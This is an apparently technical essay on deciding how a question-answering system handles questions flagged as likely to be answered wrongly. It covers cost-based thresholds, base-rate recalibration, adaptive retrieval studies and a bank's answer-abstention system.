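Flagging too many questions does little harm if the system only runs a quick search for each one, but a lot of harm if it withholds the answer. A developer therefore has to decide what the system will do with flagged questions before choosing a threshold.

### Four responses to a flag

The system can respond to a flagged question by declining to answer, asking the user for clarification, retrieving passages, or passing the question to a stronger model. A false alarm is a flagged question that the model would have answered correctly, and a miss is an unflagged question that it answers wrongly.

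| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | the user loses a right answer | the user gets a false answer |
| Ask for clarification | an unnecessary extra turn | an answer to a question the user didn't mean |
| Retrieve passages | time and computing, and sometimes a right answer spoiled by a bad passage | a false answer that a passage could have prevented |
| Use a stronger model | a higher price and often a longer wait | a false answer that the stronger model might have avoided |

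A single risk score doesn't indicate which response will help. A search might find Adam Kalai's birthday, but it can't settle whether a user asking about "the Giants" means the New York or San Francisco team. *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (2026) proposes two probes on the question's activations, one for missing knowledge and one for ambiguous or conflicting knowledge. A question about a birthday that appears only twice in the training text should score high on the first probe. If 50 documents put the birthday in May and 50 in June, the question should score high on the second. The system chooses what to do by comparing the two scores with thresholds.

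The right training labels also depend on what the system does with flagged questions. If it declines them, flagging a question the model would have declined anyway changes nothing, so the predictor should learn to predict false answers. If it searches instead, flagging that question is useful because a retrieved passage may supply the missing answer, so the predictor should learn to predict any response that isn't correct, including a refusal.

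Passing a question to a more accurate model can increase fabrication if that model guesses more readily, as Claude Fable 5.2 does compared with Gemini 4 Argon.

### A threshold from the costs

Suppose a right answer is worth V to the user, a wrong one does harm C, and declining counts as zero. If the error risk is r, answering has an expected value of (1 − r)V − rC, so the system should answer when

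r < V / (V + C)

If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, the system should decline whenever the risk is above 20%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* uses the same rule in another form. A right answer earns 1 − τ points and a wrong one loses τ, so answering has a positive expected score when the chance of being right is above τ.

This rule requires calibrated probabilities. A developer who chooses the threshold by testing many on graded questions needs only a good ranking. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, recalibrated the scores that controlled their retrieval system and then chose the thresholds again. The decisions stayed the same in all 50 combinations of signal and setting they checked. But a threshold chosen this way works well only if the graded questions resemble the ones users ask.

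### The same flag at two base rates

In this example, a flag marks 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. The model attempts all 1,000 questions in each column.

| | 40% of answers wrong | 5% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 320 of 400 | 40 of 50 |
| Right answers flagged | 120 of 600 | 190 of 950 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 320 of 440 (73%) | 40 of 230 (17%) |

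The flag separates wrong answers from right ones equally well in both columns. If the system declines flagged questions, it gives up about three right answers for every eight errors it prevents in the 40% column, and nearly five for every error it prevents in the 5% column. Declining in the 5% column is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does about five times as much harm as a right one does good. If a flag triggers a search instead, the 190 false alarms may cause only a short delay.

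Published precision figures are hard to interpret without the base rate of wrong answers. A detector in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) caught 56.9% of wrong answers on a set of science questions and wrongly flagged 29.7% of right ones. Its flags were correct 85.2% of the time, but three-quarters of the answers were wrong, so flagging every answer would have been correct 75% of the time. If only 5% of answers were wrong and the detector caught and wrongly flagged answers at the same rates, only about 9% of its flags would be correct.

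### Correcting the probability

A probability learned at one base rate needs correcting before use at another. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, gives the standard formula, which is popular in credit risk management. If p is the old base rate, q the new one and s the original score, then

corrected risk = (q/p) × s / [(q/p) × s + ((1 − q)/(1 − p)) × (1 − s)]

Suppose the base rate changes from p = 40% to q = 5%. Then q/p is 0.125 and (1 − q)/(1 − p) is 1.583. For a score of 0.5, the corrected risk is 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.7917), or about 7%. A score of 0.9 becomes 42%.

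The correction is easier to calculate with odds. The odds of an error are 2 to 3 at the old base rate and 1 to 19 at the new one, so the correction multiplies every score's odds by about 0.08. A system that should decline questions with a true risk above 20% would now have to decline those with an original score above about 0.76. If it kept its threshold at 0.20, it would decline questions with a true risk as low as 2%.

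The formula assumes that only the proportions of right and wrong answers have changed, and that each group still has the same distribution of scores. This is plausible if a service gets the same kinds of question but fewer of the hard ones, and doubtful for a new topic or model. For example, if users switch from asking about obscure people to asking about famous ones, a larger share of the errors will be associated hallucinations, which tend to get lower risk scores.

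As Tasche points out, AUROC must be the same in both settings if the assumption holds. So a change in AUROC rules the assumption out, but an unchanged AUROC doesn't prove it. The operator also needs to estimate the new base rate, which requires grading some answers. With 400 randomly chosen answers and a true rate of 5%, the estimate will usually be within about two percentage points of the true rate.

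### Good ranking with a bad threshold

A threshold can also fail while the ranking stays good, as the TriviaQA threshold for Ministral 8B did on questions about cities. For example, suppose wrong answers used to score between 0.6 and 0.9, and every score halves on a new topic. The wrong answers now all fall below a threshold of 0.5, so no error is flagged, although the AUROC is unchanged.

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, introduced the setting in which a question-answering system receives a mix of familiar and unfamiliar questions and must decide when to abstain. They trained BERT to find answers in the passages of SQuAD, then tested it on an equal mixture of SQuAD and one of five other datasets. The usual confidence score was the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer. At a confidence of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of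 the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on the other datasets. A single threshold for both would therefore accept too many unfamiliar questions.

The model still answered 40% to 50% of questions correctly on most of the other datasets, so rejecting every unfamiliar question would be too cautious. Kamath and colleagues instead trained a small classifier to predict the model's errors from passage length, answer length, and the probabilities of the five most likely answers.

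| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 48.2% |
| Classifier trained on SQuAD | 53.7% |
| Classifier trained on SQuAD and one other dataset | 56.1% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% |

The additional training dataset was never the one used in the test, so the classifier had learned something about unfamiliar questions in general. Its advantage over the model's own probabilities almost vanished when the test contained only SQuAD or only unfamiliar questions, so the problem with those probabilities was in comparing them between sources. All these scores use the answer, but a query-only score has the same problem if equal values mean different risks on different topics.

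In a more recent test, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* trained a selector to judge answers by Qwen3-14B and calibrated it on TriviaQA. Averaged over two settings of τ (0.65 and 0.85), the selector showed answers to only 30.9% of TriviaQA questions, and 14.5% of those answers were still wrong. A simpler filter, which asked the original model whether its answer was true, showed fewer answers (20.2%), and a larger share of them were wrong (23.0%).

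The selector still ranked answers well on NQ-Open, with an AUROC of 0.787. But at the threshold requiring at least a 65% chance of being correct, only 54% of the answers it showed were correct. Its average score over the two thresholds was −0.012, slightly below the score of zero for answering nothing. Strict answer matching explains some of this shortfall. After a partial human review corrected some grades, the score rose to −0.004, with an interval that included zero.

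### When a search helps

How much retrieval helps or harms depends on how good the passages are. Dong and colleagues measured how often five passages turned a wrong answer into a right one (a rescue) and a right answer into a wrong one (a harm). They gave Qwen3-8B the same TriviaQA questions with passages from either a small pool prepared for each question, which usually contained the answer, or an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages.

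| | Prepared pools | Wikipedia index |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without passages | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Accuracy with five passages | 84.1% | 55.5% |
| Questions rescued | 33.7% | 14.7% |
| Questions harmed | 3.7% | 13.2% |

If a is the share of wrong answers that the passages fix and b the share of right answers that they spoil, a search improves the expected accuracy when r × a > (1 − r) × b, or

r > b / (a + b)

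For the pools, a is 0.337/0.459 = 0.73 and b is 0.037/0.541 = 0.07, so searching improves expected accuracy once the error risk is above about 9%. For the Wikipedia index, a is 0.32 and b is 0.24, which raises the threshold to 43%. The same predictor therefore needs very different thresholds for the two sources, even before counting search time. This calculation holds a and b constant across all levels of risk. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) also found that retrieval lowered accuracy on questions where the model had little uncertainty.

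Dong and colleagues prove that choosing perfectly when to search can beat the better of always searching and never searching by at most the smaller of the rescue and harm rates. That limit is 3.7 points for the pools and 13.2 for Wikipedia. With good passages, always searching is hard to beat unless the number of searches is limited.

Their own policy used the probability of an answer written without passages. They compared it with the best policy that ignored the question, such as searching for a random half of the questions. With a budget averaging half a passage per question, their policy was 1.0 to 7.5 points more accurate in all seven settings. With a budget of one passage or more, it gained substantially only with the Wikipedia index, by up to 5.1 points for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA.

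Qwen3-8B takes about 107 milliseconds to write that first answer on TriviaQA, compared with 132 to retrieve one Wikipedia passage and answer from it. The policy therefore has to skip the search for at least 81% of questions to save time over always retrieving one passage. This delay is the best practical argument for query-only prediction in retrieval. Most of it comes from generating tokens, so a probe that needs only one pass over the question would start saving time at a much lower skip rate. However, it would have to rank questions nearly as well, and Dong and colleagues didn't test one.

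### Question features against uncertainty

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 methods for deciding when to retrieve, using Llama 3.1 8B, BM25 and 500 questions from each of six datasets. Twenty-seven were standard uncertainty measures, such as the entropy of the answer's tokens or the similarity of several sampled answers. The five main ones had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.74 for predicting whether the model could answer without retrieval. They needed at most about two calls to the model per question, while one of the more complex systems needed between 28 and 80.

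A system's final accuracy is a poor guide to how well it detects missing knowledge. DRAGIN, which can search several times while writing, had the highest accuracy on TriviaQA but an AUROC of only 0.52. SeaKR, which checks the consistency of the model's internal states, had an AUROC of 0.78 on TriviaQA but 0.37 on 2WikiMultihopQA, which has multi-step questions. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained the uncertainty methods on one dataset and used them on another, answer accuracy usually fell by less than 4%. The methods' accuracy in predicting missing knowledge often fell further, and the systems tended to search more.

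These uncertainty measures all require the model to answer first. In *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) asked whether outside information could replace them, using the same model, retriever and datasets. They tested 27 features in seven groups, including page views, mention counts, the type of question and its complexity. A classifier trained on each group decided whether to retrieve. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the reference answer. It leaves out the group that measures passage relevance, because those features are available only after a search.

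| Dataset | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | Best feature group | Best uncertainty measure | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 49.6 | 49.8 | 51.2 | 60.8 |
| SQuAD | 17.6 | 31.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 | 36.0 |
| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 61.0 | 64.0 | 65.0 | 73.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 31.8 | 37.4 | 38.4 | 38.4 | 50.0 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 46.0 |
| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 16.4 |

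Marina and colleagues conclude that outside features match the uncertainty methods with much less computation. The two approaches perform similarly mainly because neither does much better than a fixed policy. With 500 questions per dataset, the largest advantage over the better fixed policy is five questions for any feature group and eight for any uncertainty measure. A perfect choice would gain between 24 and 63. Picking the best method for each dataset after seeing the results also inflates the figures for both approaches.

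The popularity classifier mostly learned whether always retrieving or never retrieving suited each dataset better. It retrieved for 84% to 100% of questions on five of the datasets and for 15% on TriviaQA, where retrieval lowers accuracy on average. Its TriviaQA score of 63.2 was still slightly below the score for never retrieving. A service that gets a single, stable kind of question could do nearly as well by testing both fixed policies once and using the better one.

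### Combining the signals

The evidence so far for combining popularity, wording and activations is discouraging, even though they measure different things. When Marina and colleagues gave a classifier all their outside features together with the uncertainty measures, it did worse than the best single group or measure on five of the six datasets. On HotpotQA it scored 37.8, compared with 41.0 for always retrieving. The exception was MuSiQue, where it scored 11.2 and the outside features without uncertainty scored 12.2, eight questions more than the best single method. But both combinations use the relevance of the retrieved passages, so they save no more searches than the selective retrieval of Dado and colleagues, which saves none.

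Marina and colleagues found strong correlations between many of the features, which suggests that they can substitute for one another. An obscure name, for example, has few page views and few mentions, and tends to leave the model uncertain. Each added feature then brings little new information but gives the classifier another chance to fit noise.

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) tested popularity separately. They asked six models for the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players, and trained a small network to predict whether each answer was right.

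| Information used | Right and wrong answers classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Popularity of the question's subject | 64.5% |
| Probability of the answer | 77.1% |
| Probability and the subject's popularity | 77.9% |
| Probability and the number of documents mentioning both subject and answer | 82.6% |
| Probability and all popularity measures | 83.7% |

Combining signals helped here, but nearly all the gain came from information about the answer. The subject's popularity, the only one of these measures available before the model answers, added 0.8 percentage points. The model often replaces an unknown director with a better-known one, and counting how often the film and that director appear together can reveal the substitution. A query-only predictor can't make this check because it has no answer to examine.

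Counting joint mentions also helped less on new kinds of question. It raised the AUROC from 0.835 to 0.876 when Ni and colleagues trained and tested on the same dataset, but only from 0.828 to 0.845 when they trained and tested on different datasets.

None of these studies adds mention counts and wording features to a probe on the question's activations. The small gap between page views and activations in the experiment by Cheang and colleagues suggests that counts would add little for unfamiliar names. Wording features might add more, for instance by identifying questions with a familiar subject but no clear referent.

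### An abstention system in use

The bank Capital One runs a system that withholds doubtful answers from its customer-support agents. The agents ask questions about internal procedures, and the system retrieves passages from about 8,500 documents and writes an answer. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (Huang, Datla and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system determines whether to show that answer. Llama 3.1 8B processes the question, passages and finished answer, and a small network takes the activations at the answer's tokens, in order, and outputs a confidence score. The training data came from agents' ratings and experts' checks of the answers.

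The confidence score had an AUROC of 0.772, compared with 0.663 for a method based on token probabilities. Without screening, 90% of answers were right. At a threshold of 0.5, the system withheld 29.9% of answers, and 95% of the rest were right.

For every 1,000 answers, that means the number of wrong ones shown fell from 100 to about 35 or 40. But roughly 240 of the 299 withheld answers were right, so the flag was correct only about one time in five, largely because so few answers were wrong to begin with.

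A lower threshold looks like the better tradeoff. At 0.1, the system withheld only 14.4% of answers, and 94% of those it showed were right. Raising the threshold to 0.5 withheld another 155 answers per 1,000, of which roughly 140 were right. The system therefore withheld about nine right answers for each additional error it caught. This ratio is uncertain because the published figures are rounded, but it gives an idea of how much worse a wrong answer must be than a withheld right one to justify the higher threshold.

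Taking the activations from the middle layer instead of the last one cut the average time for the confidence score from 206 to 127 milliseconds. At similar coverage, 97% of the answers shown were right. The score still requires a second run of the model after it has written the answer. With a query-only flag, the system could skip that run and wouldn't have to write answers that it then withholds, but Huang and colleagues didn't test whether such a flag would be accurate enough.
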